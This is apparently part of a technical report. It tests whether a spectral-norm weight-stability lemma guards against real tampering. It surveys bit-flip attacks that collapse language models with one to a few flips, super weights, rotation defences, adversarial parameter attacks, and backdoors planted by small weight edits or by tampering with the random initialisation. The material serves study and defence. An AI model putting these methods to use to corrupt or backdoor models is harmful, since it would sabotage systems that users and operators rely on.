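Feature learning moves the hidden matrices by order 1 at every width, far more than Lemma 8.2 allows. Training also makes the layers dependent on each other, so the directions that they stretch most can line up, and the damage can then grow as it does in a chain of single neurons.

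Losing the lemma matters little for shallow networks. The product bound's limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ for ten layers is about 65 times the lemma's limit at width 4096 with C = 1, and it covers the output as well as the hidden layers. With these values, the product bound becomes the more restrictive of the two only beyond about 15 layers, because its limit shrinks exponentially with depth.

The table compares the two regimes for one output, with the depth, data and margin fixed and logarithms left out.

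| | Near-initialisation | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the readout, for activations of length 1 | √m | constant |
| Movement of each hidden matrix in training | order 1/√m | order 1 |
| Movement of the hidden activations in training | order 1/√m | order 1 |
| Output movement per unit of ω | order √m | no growth with m |
| Tolerated radius | order 1/√m | no systematic change with m |
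| Trained weights within the range of Lemma 8.2 | only at extreme width | never |

In both regimes, the tolerated radius changes with width in the same way as the distance the weights move during training, so extra width doesn't increase the radius relative to that distance. The wide feature-learning network has a larger radius in absolute terms, but this is due to its smaller readout rather than its width.

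### How far practical networks travel

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training often leaves the region their theory covers, but they don't say how far the weights move. They trained a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points between epochs 5 and 160. The gradient stayed large, and following it still lowered the loss, which suggests that their description of training holds beyond the region covered by their proofs. But the plots cover only the gradient and the most negatively curved direction, so they don't test the worst change an attacker could make.

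An optimiser's update rule gives a rough idea of how far training moves the weights. Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, describe several common optimisers as taking the steepest step under a particular matrix norm. Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, uses the spectral norm, so its steps have the same form as the attacker's best first-order change under a spectral budget, but with the opposite sign. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step moves each matrix by about 0.001 in spectral norm. For ten layers at width 4096, with C = 1, that is about 18,000 times the whole budget of Lemma 8.2.

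Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, moves them further from their starting values. In the usual form that Xu and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, only about 0.005 per cent of the starting matrix remains after 100,000 steps. Unless the updates restore it, each hidden matrix has moved by roughly its entire initial spectral norm of 2.83. These settings are illustrative, and direct measurements on trained networks would be better evidence.

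### Bounds that don't depend on the random start

Two papers from 2026 bound the effect of weight changes without reference to initialisation, so their results also apply to trained weights. The purpose of both is to find learning rates that work equally well for small and large networks.

Xu and colleagues remove the dependence on width by replacing the usual length of a vector with an average over its entries, such as the root mean square, and measuring each matrix by how much it can increase that average. For square hidden matrices, the root-mean-square version is the ordinary spectral norm. For the readout, it is √m times the spectral norm, so a fixed limit on it amounts to a readout of constant norm when activations have length 1. If all these norms are at most C, their Theorem 1 bounds the change in loss by the largest change to any layer times a constant independent of width.

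The averaging matters most for limits on individual weights. A vector of m ones has a largest entry of 1, but its entries sum to m. If a proof bounds each layer's largest output and then uses that to bound the sum at the next layer, the bound becomes m times looser each time. Under the averaged norm, the size of a weight change is m times its largest entry, so the theorem gives no width-independent protection against an attacker who can change every weight by up to a fixed amount.

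The theorem assumes bounded weights, a loss with bounded derivatives and a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU. The exclusion is not essential, because this theorem's proof uses only the activation function's first derivative, and the product bound above gives a similar result for ReLUs. A bigger problem is that the constant grows quickly with depth. With C = 3 and ten layers, a single term in it is already about 30 million. Weight decay keeps the weights bounded, as Xu and colleagues point out, but a decay rate of 0.1 guarantees only that their norm stays below about 10.

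Their Theorem 2 bounds how fast the gradient can change. In the spectral geometry that Muon uses, this bound grows like √m because curvature depends on the squares of the changes to individual neurons. If a change with a root mean square of 1 falls entirely on one neuron, that neuron moves by √m, and the squares have a root mean square of √m. Measuring each row of the matrix separately prevents this concentration. The result limits how far an attacker can trust a first-order calculation, but it doesn't weaken Theorem 1's bound on the loss.

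Xu and colleagues used the theory to design MOGA, an optimiser that rescales the rows or columns of each gradient. When they pre-trained GPT-2 and LLaMA language models with it, the best peak learning rate was nearly the same across quite different model sizes. On the smaller models, the version that rescales rows matched or beat Muon and the widely used AdamW.

Depth is the subject of a follow-up by Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*. They study residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

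```
y_k = y_{k−1} + (β/K) · f_k(y_{k−1})    for k = 1, …, K
```

Each function f_k is a branch, β is a constant, and K is the number of branches. If each branch can stretch distances by at most a factor of q, a disturbance grows by at most a factor of 1 + βq/K per layer and e^(βq) over the whole network. With β = q = 1, the bound for the whole network is below 2.72 at any depth. Without the factor 1/K, it would be 2^K, which is 1,024 for ten branches and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128.

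The same factor limits the new error introduced by each branch. Changing one branch's weights by ω moves the signal by at most order ω/K, so changing all K branches moves it by at most order ω. The loss therefore changes by at most a constant times ω, however deep the network is. A similar argument gives a depth-independent bound on how fast the gradient changes.

Unlike Lemma 8.2, this theorem doesn't require random weights or large width. It requires smooth branches whose constants don't grow with depth, and it holds the width fixed. Wong and colleagues show that standard fully connected and attention blocks can meet these conditions under mild assumptions. The constants can still be large. If β = 1 and a branch contains two matrices of spectral norm 3, then q can be 9, and e⁹ is about 8,100. The exponential growth now depends on how much each branch stretches distances, not on the number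 of layers.

Wong and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers. Muon and MOGA reached low loss in the same range of learning rates at every depth, while AdamW's best rate was lower in the deepest models. For image classifiers with 8, 16 and 32 residual blocks, each of the three MOGA settings did best at the same tested rate.

These results support the theory of learning rates more than they support any claim about attacks. A shared learning rate suggests that curvature stays similar as networks get deeper. But the damage from a small attack depends mainly on the slope of the output and the margin, which a comparison of learning rates doesn't measure.

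## Do bit flips fit inside a spectral-norm budget?

A bit flip rarely fits within the theorem's budget, yet most bit flips do no noticeable harm. For ten layers of width 4096 and C = 1, Lemma 8.2 allows each hidden matrix to change by at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in spectral norm. If the weights are stored in eight bits, flipping even the lowest bit of one weight exceeds that limit by a factor of about 17,000. Such a flip barely changes the output of a random network, but researchers have made trained language models produce nonsense by flipping a single bit. The damage depends much more on which weight changes than on the spectral norm of the change.

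### From flipped bits to changed matrices

A change of δ to a single entry has spectral norm δ, and the combined norm of k such changes in one matrix lies between δ and √k·δ. It equals δ when no two entries share a row or column, because the changes then have no neuron in common. It equals √k·δ when all the changes are in one row and have the same sign, because their effects add in a single neuron. A hundred changes of 0.12 can therefore have a spectral norm anywhere from 0.12 to 1.2.

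The number format determines δ. A common 8-bit format stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, multiplied by a scale shared across a matrix or row. Engineers usually set the scale so that the largest weight becomes 127. The top bit contributes −128, so flipping it changes a weight by almost the size of the largest weight in the matrix. In a Gaussian matrix of width 4096, the largest of the 16.8 million weights is typically about 0.12, so flipping the top bit changes a weight by about 0.12, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00095.

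A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and flipping a bit in the exponent can change its value enormously. In standard 16-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of an ordinary small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶, which turns 0.02 into about 1,311. Many language models use bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

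The table shows these flips for one weight of about 0.02 in a random network with ten layers of width 4096 and a single output of typical size 1.

| Format | Bit flipped | Change in the weight | Multiple of the lemma's budget | Typical movement of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | lowest | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8-bit integer | lowest | 0.00095 | 17,000 | 0.00001 |
| 16-bit float | sign | 0.04 | 730,000 | 0.0006 |
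| 8-bit integer | top | 0.12 | 2.2 million | 0.002 |
| 16-bit float | top exponent bit | 1,311 | 24 billion | 18 |

The last column is the change in the weight multiplied by the activation of its input neuron, about 0.02, and by the output's sensitivity to the neuron it feeds, about 1. This calculation applies only when both neurons are on. For the small changes, at least one is off about three quarters of the time, and the output then doesn't change.

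For a 32-bit weight of this size, the lemma covers a single flip only if it is in one of the five lowest bits. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem. Covering every top-bit flip in the 8-bit matrix would need an ω of about 0.12, which also permits the rank-one attack on the last hidden matrix that moves the output by about 5.5. No guarantee of a stable output could hold at that budget, even though no single flip in that matrix moves the output by more than about 0.03.

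By a rough count, an attacker who can flip only the top bits of weights in one 8-bit matrix would need more than a hundred well-placed flips to move the random network's output by 3 on one input. Trained networks are much more fragile.

### From thirteen flips to one

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) used gradients to choose which bits to flip in image classifiers with 8-bit weights. For ResNet-18, which has 93.5 million weight bits, a median of 13 flips over five trials was enough to push accuracy on ImageNet below 0.2 per cent. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores 0.1 per cent.

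Language models have hundreds of times more weights, but this redundancy does not reliably protect them. *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) replaced the repeated gradient calculations with an evolutionary search called GenBFA, and broke an 8-bit model with 8 billion parameters using three flips. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) needed only one flip for most of the models it tested. Both papers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question.

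| Source | Model | Format | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | AlexNet | 8-bit | 17 | 56.1% | below 0.2% |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 13 | 69.5% | below 0.2% |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 8-bit | 11 | 73.1% | below 0.2% |
| Das and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 8-bit | 3 | 67.3% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 8-bit | 1 | 69% | 0% |
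| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit | 1 | 79% | 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | bfloat16 | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 8-bit | 5 | 64% | 4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | bfloat16 | 1 | 72% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues allowed a flip only if the new value stayed between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer, partly because extreme values are easy to detect and can crash the program. The single-flip results therefore do not come from extremely large weights, and the spectral norm of the change is at most the gap between the layer's smallest and largest weights. In the Gaussian matrix that gap is about 0.24, and a flip within it would move a random network's output by at most about 0.07.

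They tested seven models on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. In bfloat16, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. When they attacked only the 8-bit weights, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases. The exceptions were Gemma3-12B on both tests and Qwen3-4B on SST-2.

These are the best results of three runs, each scored on 100 questions. A fall from 77 per cent to zero is too large to be sampling error, and a single success is enough to show that a critical bit exists. The counts of critical bits are less reliable, because one table in the paper lists 4 and another lists 39 for what appears to be the same Llama model, test and format.

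Which bits an attacker flips matters more than how many. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, a 32-bit model, and left its SST-2 accuracy at 94 per cent. Their own attack reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip. When they excluded the most vulnerable component of the Llama model from the attack, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that could each reduce accuracy to nearly zero when flipped alone.

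*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also compared flipping selected bits with flipping random ones, in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Mean accuracy was 0.052 for the most damaging group of selected bits and 0.573 for random bits. The paper does not make clear how many bits each trial flipped, so I would give this comparison less weight than the others.

All of these attacks ruin the model's output on almost any input, which a user would soon notice. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used up to 50 flips to make Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models give chosen false answers to selected questions. Their attack affected unrelated questions much less than earlier attacks did. They also consider 8-bit weights harder to attack than bfloat16 weights, because a flipped 8-bit weight can't leave its fixed range.

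### The same flip in a different model

The studies above searched for the most damaging bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often candidates from existing search methods do serious damage on their own. They took the top 64 candidates from each of five methods, including those of *Bit-Flip Attack* and *AttentionBreaker*, then flipped one bit of an 8-bit weight at a time and restored the model after each test.

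That gives 320 candidates per model, although the same bit may appear on more than one list. Adding up the five lists gives these totals for MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy before | Candidates that cost 10–50% of it | Candidates that cost at least 50% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 83 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 3 | 120 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 2 | 3 |

Llama-2-7B looks much sturdier than Mistral-7B here largely because of the scoring. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy. Llama-2-7B starts at 47.1 per cent, so if it collapses completely to guessing, it loses only 47 per cent of its accuracy and falls in the milder column. The other measurements suggest that this happened. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. It rose from 8.43 to over 1,000 for 61 of the 64 candidates from the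 *AttentionBreaker* method.

The scoring method probably also explains why Guo and colleagues report accuracies of zero. They required the model's output to match the answer exactly, so a model that outputs nonsense scores zero. Wang and colleagues appear to have compared only how highly the model ranked each of the four options, so a broken model scores the same as random guessing. For 60 of the same 64 candidates, Llama-2-7B's top-ranked word was not A, B, C or D on at least 90 per cent of questions. Often it was the same string every time, such as a line break.

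Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and contain one of these language models as a component. They didn't search for new bits, even though further training had in some cases changed the weights. Each of the 64 candidates from the *AttentionBreaker* method at least halved the accuracy of all three models built on Llama-2-7B. For models built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 did so. These questions have open-ended answers, so a broken model no longer gets a quarter of them right by luck.

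The critical positions belong to a structure that the original training created and later training largely preserved. An attacker can therefore study a public model and damage another built from it without seeing the second model's weights.

Gemma-2-2B held up much better, as did the vision-language models built on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how extreme their largest activations are. They didn't test this, but another study links critical bits directly to extreme activations.

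### Tracing a collapse to one bit

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) first tested random bit flips rather than flips chosen by an attacker. They took OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, and flipped each bit of its main weight matrices with probability 0.0003. Given the model's size, that is about 200,000 flips per trial. They ran 500 trials and counted a trial as catastrophic if the model's perplexity rose above 100. The undamaged model's perplexity is about 25.

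Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most trials, but 26 of the 500 were catastrophic, and the worst reached 6,442. For some of the catastrophic trials, Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flips responsible and replayed individual flips in a clean copy of the model. In these cases, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse, and the other 200,000 or so flips were mostly harmless.

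If each of the 26 failures came from a single critical bit, the failure rate of 5.2 per cent at this flip probability implies about 180 such bits out of roughly 680 million. A random flip would then hit one about once in four million tries, so a model can look robust in tests with random faults and still fail when someone chooses the bit.

Liu and Chen examined three single-bit failures in detail, each a flip of a weight's top bit.

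| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Peak activation at the affected input | Rank among the layer's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

In each case the damaged weight multiplies one of the largest activations in its layer. Changing a weight by δ changes the total input to the neuron it feeds by δ times the activation it multiplies, so the same flip does far more damage when that activation is 6 than when it is 0.1.

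These models are transformers, which Lemma 8.2 doesn't cover, but the single-layer limit of ω times the length of the incoming vector h still applies to each of their weight matrices. A flip of size ω at input j moves the layer's totals by ω·|h_j|, so a single flip achieves a fraction of the worst case equal to |h_j| divided by the length of h.

In the random network of width 4096, this fraction is typically 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, and about 8 per cent for the largest activation. In the OPT-125M layer, Liu and Chen show one input reaching about 6 while those around it typically stay within 0.2 of zero. If all 767 other inputs stayed within that range, it would make up at least 73 per cent of the vector's length. Another input peaks even higher, and if both peak on the same word, the fraction is closer to a half. Either way, one flipped bit does a large part of the most damage that a change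 with the same spectral norm could do to that layer.

A random network has no such inputs because each activation is a sum of thousands of independent terms of similar size. The training objective doesn't require activations to stay similar in size.

### Outlier weights

Changing a single weight can ruin a language model even when the change is not a bit flip. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that a tiny fraction of unusually large weights, such as 0.01 per cent, matters disproportionately to a model's quality. In a model with billions of weights, that fraction is still hundreds of thousands. The paper narrows them down to a handful, and in some models to one. Apple's summary of the work, *The Super Weight*, reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero leaves the model unable to produce meaningful text. Perplexity rises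 about a thousandfold, and accuracy falls to guessing level.

Setting a weight to zero is a change no larger than the weight itself. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, made the model only slightly worse. Removing each of those larger weights would use more of a spectral-norm budget, so here too ranking changes by norm puts less harmful ones first.

According to Apple, a super weight produces a rare, very large activation that often persists through later layers. This complements Liu and Chen's findings. Some weights are critical because they create an extreme activation that the model relies on, and others because they multiply such an activation, which magnifies any error in them.

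Large weights alone aren't enough to tell which models are vulnerable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In two models from other families, zeroing the largest weights had no effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon depends on the pattern of extreme activations in each model family.

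Outlier weights can also make bit flips larger. If a whole 8-bit matrix shares one scale, its largest weight sets the size of every top-bit flip. An outlier ten times larger than the other weights makes flips in those weights ten times larger. Giving each row its own scale, as Liu and Chen do, confines this effect to the outlier's row.

### Spreading out the extreme activations

If damage comes from extreme activations, a defender can try to remove the extremes without changing what the network computes. Liu and Chen do this with a rotation Q, a matrix that preserves the length of every vector. They replace the layer's calculation Wh with

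```
(W Qᵀ)(Q h)
```

which gives the same result in exact arithmetic, because QᵀQ is the identity. The computer now stores WQᵀ, rounded to eight bits again, and rotates the activations each time the model runs.

One of Liu and Chen's rotations, applied to two inputs, turns (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Repeating this k times in a suitable pattern spreads one activation over 2ᵏ positions and divides its size in each by 2^(k/2). Spread over all 4,096 inputs, Llama-2-7B's peak of 9.44 contributes about 0.15 to each. The rotated activations can still exceed 0.15, because contributions from several inputs can add up in one position. Liu and Chen measure the peaks on sample text beforehand and mix the inputs with the highest peaks most thoroughly.

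The rotation gives no protection against an adversary with a spectral-norm budget. Every change to W has a rotated counterpart with the same spectral norm and the same effect, so the tolerated radius in that norm doesn't change, apart from rounding. The defence works against bit flips because the attacker can't make arbitrary changes, and a change that used to need one flipped bit now requires changing thousands of weights.

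Liu and Chen measured this by rebuilding the three single-bit failures in the rotated models, which took 1,906 bit changes for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. But when they ran the gradient-guided search from *Bit-Flip Attack* on the rotated OPT-125M, perplexity passed 100 after only 79 flips. That is milder damage than the rebuilt failure caused, but it shows that these counts are not the minimum for a harmful attack, as Liu and Chen acknowledge.

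The same search gives the best evidence for the defence. Without protection, all eight language models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M exceeded it at flip 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B at flip 99, while the other six had not exceeded it after 100 flips. The attacker could see the rotated weights and their gradients. A better search might succeed with fewer flips, just as later searches reduced the number needed for language models from three to one.

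Most of the benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, an earlier method that rotates activations to make low-precision weights more accurate, did about as well on the five largest models. On the three smallest, it failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips.

Liu and Chen also tested whether extreme activations are the cause. They kept the pattern and amount of mixing the same but assigned inputs to it at random, so some extreme inputs received little mixing. After 100 targeted bit flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 181,000 with the random assignment and 5.31 with the original. Before the attack, the two versions had nearly the same perplexity.

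They also repeated the random-fault test with 1,000 trials on each of four models. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4 per cent of trials without protection and in none with the rotation. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B also had no failures with the rotation, but this is weak evidence on its own because each had failed only once without it. The worst cases are more informative, as Llama-2-7B's highest perplexity fell from 934 to 6.36 even though each trial flipped about 15.5 million bits.

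The rotation adds moderate overhead. In four models, it increased storage by at most 0.6 per cent, the time to process a prompt by 5 to 14 per cent, and the time to produce each word by up to 10 per cent.

A rotation doesn't prevent damage outside the main matrices. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) propose a way to find damage after it occurs. If a clean copy of the model exists, they compare its internal activations with those of the damaged model. Otherwise, they scale each block of layers up and down by as much as 40 per cent and look for the block where this changes the model's error most. They can then restore the affected weights from the clean copy or, without one, turn down the faulty block.

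Liu and Chen's rotation protects only the 8-bit weights of the large matrices. It leaves out word embeddings, the scales that convert whole numbers back into weights, and the normalisation parameters, which rescale each activation separately and so can't simply be rotated. A flip in one scale changes a whole row of weights. These exclusions matter in Gemma3-12B. When Guo and colleagues attacked only its 8-bit weights, no single flip they tried pushed MMLU accuracy below chance. When they could also flip bits in parameters kept in 16-bit format, such as those for normalisation, one flip reduced accuracy from 73 per cent to zero.

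## Does stability limit an attacker who edits or retrains the weights?

Stability hardly limits an attacker who edits or retrains the weights. Most parameter tampering changes a great many weights slightly, so a norm budget describes it much better than it describes bit flips. But the changes in published attacks are far larger than the limit in Lemma 8.2, and some attacks preserve the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs while corrupting it on inputs that the attacker picks later.

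### Keeping the accuracy and removing the robustness

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail when someone alters them slightly. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for small weight changes that worsen this weakness while barely affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs. The user doesn't notice the tampering, but slight alterations can now make the network misclassify many more inputs.

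Their first theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of width m. The attacker may change each weight by up to δ, and afterwards each of the input's p coordinates by up to ε. For a given input x that the network classifies correctly, harmful weights exist within these limits if

```
m > 2G / (c · η · min{ε·δ·(p−1), b})
```

Here G is an upper bound on the gap between any two outputs near x, at least a fraction η of the hidden activations exceed b, and every neuron's readout weights for any two classes differ by more than c.

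The proof shows why width helps the attacker. The attacker picks a vector v perpendicular to x, with entries between −1 and 1 and a length of at least √(p−1). They add δv to the incoming weights of every neuron that favours a chosen wrong class and subtract it from those of the other neurons. The output for x stays the same because v is perpendicular to x. For the altered input x + εv, each neuron's input shifts by at least ε·δ·(p−1) in the direction that favours the wrong class, and these shifts add up over all active neurons.

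For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, the theorem requires a width of about 4,150 when ε = 8/255, δ = 0.001, G = 10, c = b = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The attack changes no weight by more than 0.001, but the spectral norm of the change is at least 3.6, which is larger than that of an entire Gaussian matrix of width 4096 (2.83). A modest limit on the spectral norm of the change would therefore rule out this attack.

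With a Gaussian readout, extra width doesn't help to satisfy the width condition. The constant c depends on the neuron whose readout weights for two classes are closest together, and that smallest difference shrinks like 1/m, so m·c doesn't grow. Summing over the neurons in the proof, instead of using the smallest difference for all of them, should fix this.

A second theorem covers a distribution of inputs. The attacker hides the change in directions that ordinary inputs never use, one for each of the d classes. Accuracy stays the same, but at least half of the inputs gain a misclassified neighbour. The term ε·δ·(p−1) becomes ε·δ/d, which raises the required width in the example to about 130 million. Yu and colleagues say CIFAR-10 clearly satisfies the assumption that such unused directions exist. I doubt this, because the proof needs directions exactly perpendicular to every image, and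 tens of thousands of colour photographs probably leave no such direction.

The analysis of deep networks measures robustness by the squared distance to the decision boundary, estimated from the slope of the output with respect to the input. The attacker adds a change to each layer's weights that gives zero when applied to the current activations, so the output stays the same but becomes more sensitive to changes in the input. The layers' contributions to the squared slope add up, so the squared distance can fall roughly like 1/L, where L is the depth. The result for a single input assumes that every neuron in every layer responds to that input. Read literally, this excludes any ReLU network if even one neuron is off at that input. The result for a whole distribution of inputs only requires its slope conditions to hold with a certain probability.

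The experiments are more convincing. Yu and colleagues attacked the weights of two CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to withstand altered images, and limited each weight's change to a percentage of its value. The last column gives accuracy after a second attack changes each colour value in the images by up to 8/255.

| Network | Change to each weight | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
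|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | none | 80% | 45% |
| VGG19 | random, up to 10% | 78% | 34% |
| VGG19 | chosen, up to 10% | 77% | 8% |
| ResNet56 | none | 83% | 49% |
| ResNet56 | random, up to 10% | 81% | 45.5% |
| ResNet56 | chosen, up to 10% | 87% | 1% |

When changes to VGG19's weights were limited to 2 per cent, those chosen by an attacker did hardly more damage than random ones. But the same limit was enough for an attacker to target a single image. Yu and colleagues took 100 images that had resisted alteration and tailored a weight change to each. The network still labelled all 100 images correctly, but each became vulnerable to alteration.

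They also varied the size of VGG19. With a 4 per cent limit, the attack reduced accuracy on altered images from 45 to 30 per cent in the original network and from 44 to 19 per cent in one with 32 more layers. In a network 2.5 times as wide, accuracy fell from 44 to 30 per cent, so width made little difference.

Yu and colleagues do not report the spectral norms of the weight changes, which can vary widely under the same percentage limit. If every weight in a Gaussian matrix of width 4096 changes by 10 per cent, the spectral norm of the change is about 0.28 when the signs of the changes are random and about 7.2 when they are all the same.

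### Backdoors in trained weights

A backdoor makes a network misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a particular patch of pixels. Attackers usually plant one by corrupting the training data. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead asked whether they could add a backdoor to a trained network by changing each weight by no more than a set limit. Their trigger, a black 5 × 5 pixel square in one corner of the image, was meant to make the network answer "dog". The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.005 per weight.

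| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered images labelled "dog" | Length of the change relative to all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.3% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 5.7% |

With a tighter limit of 0.002, the trigger worked on 18, 37 and 75 per cent of images respectively, so the deeper networks were easier to attack. With a limit of 0.01, a one-word trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time in two kinds of text classifier. The weight vector moved by only 0.5 to 2.4 per cent of its length.

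Garg and colleagues report three norms of the change but not the spectral norm. For a Gaussian matrix of width 4096, a change with 5.7 per cent of the matrix's length could have a spectral norm anywhere from 0.08 to 5.1. Even 0.08 is more than a million times what Lemma 8.2 permits at that width with ten layers and C = 1, so the lemma would not cover such a change whatever its spectral norm. The spectral norm would matter for any guarantee that permitted changes of a realistic size.

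### When the attacker also picks the input

A larger budget would not make Lemma 8.2 cover backdoors, because the lemma fixes its list of inputs before the weights are drawn. Suppose the list has 1,000 inputs and the width is 4,096. The activations entering a given layer span at most 1,000 directions, which leaves at least 3,096 unused. The attacker picks a unit vector v in the unused directions and adds ω·u·vᵀ to that layer's weight matrix, where u is any unit vector. Every input on the list keeps the same output, however large ω is. The lemma's conclusion still holds for those inputs, but it doesn't apply to a new input whose activations point partly along v.

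Hiding the damage in this way requires a weight change with a larger spectral norm. If the trigger gives the activations a component of only 0.1 along v, the attacker needs ten times the ω of a direct attack. For the random network of width 10,000, the attacker then needs an ω of 0.42 instead of 0.042 to shift the output by 3 through the last hidden matrix.

A dishonest trainer can also tamper with the random draw of the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a client who pays someone else to train a network. In one of their constructions, the network has a single layer of ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights and compares their average activation with a threshold. The trainer picks a secret direction s with few non-zero coordinates and draws weights whose variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 in every other direction.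 Adding a multiple of s to an input then raises the average activation above the threshold.

The trigger input depends on the weights through s, so the calculation for a vector fixed in advance no longer applies. The weights aren't properly Gaussian either, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the client has no efficient way to distinguish them from honestly generated weights, even with access to every weight. Their argument assumes the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no fast algorithm can detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network.

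This tampering is equivalent to adding a sizeable rank-one change to an honest Gaussian matrix. With θ = 1 and a square matrix, the change's spectral norm is about 21 per cent of the honest matrix's. The client can't measure the change because the honest matrix never existed, and a limit on distance only helps someone who has a trustworthy copy to measure from.

The ReLU version is a proof of concept, and its printed parameters allow backdoors that are easy to detect. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, θ = 1 and a secret direction s with ten non-zero coordinates, the weights on those ten inputs have a variance of 1.1. This is seven standard errors above normal, so a simple check of variances would find them. With a hundred non-zero coordinates, the excess is smaller than one standard error. The trigger is also large, because the proof takes inputs of length 1 and adds more than 1/θ times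 s, which would noticeably raise the average even in a network without the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' main construction uses cosine neurons, needs a much smaller trigger relative to the input, and relies on better-studied problems from cryptography.

Training the network further can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, which means gradient descent never changes it. They also propose averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of the input, a defence that works whatever the weights are. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes this average by at most 3.85·r/σ. Limiting the change to 0.5 for a trigger of length 1 would, by this bound, take σ = 7.7 per coordinate,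 enough noise to obscure an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is the usual way to tamper with a language model whose weights are public. Published measurements suggest that it makes small changes almost everywhere. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that one harmless fine-tune moved a model's weights by 6.34 in Frobenius norm, or 0.44 per cent of their total norm of 1,427. In the layers it lists, only 6 or 7 per cent of the weights kept exactly the same stored value, compared with 81 per cent in the word embeddings. The model makes decisions about text and does not chat, so these figures may not carry over to chat models.

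The total of 6.34 is an upper limit on the spectral norm of the change to any single matrix, which could be far smaller. Other work uses measures that are just as hard to convert to a spectral norm. *TopoTuner* (2026) averages the absolute change per weight in language models, and *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) divides Frobenius norms in models for satellite images. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) shows why Frobenius norms are hard to convert. Adding noise to different selections of weights in random matrices gave nearly the same Frobenius norm, but one selection raised the spectral norm far more than the others. That selection also had the largest effect on the spectral norm in Llama-2-7B.

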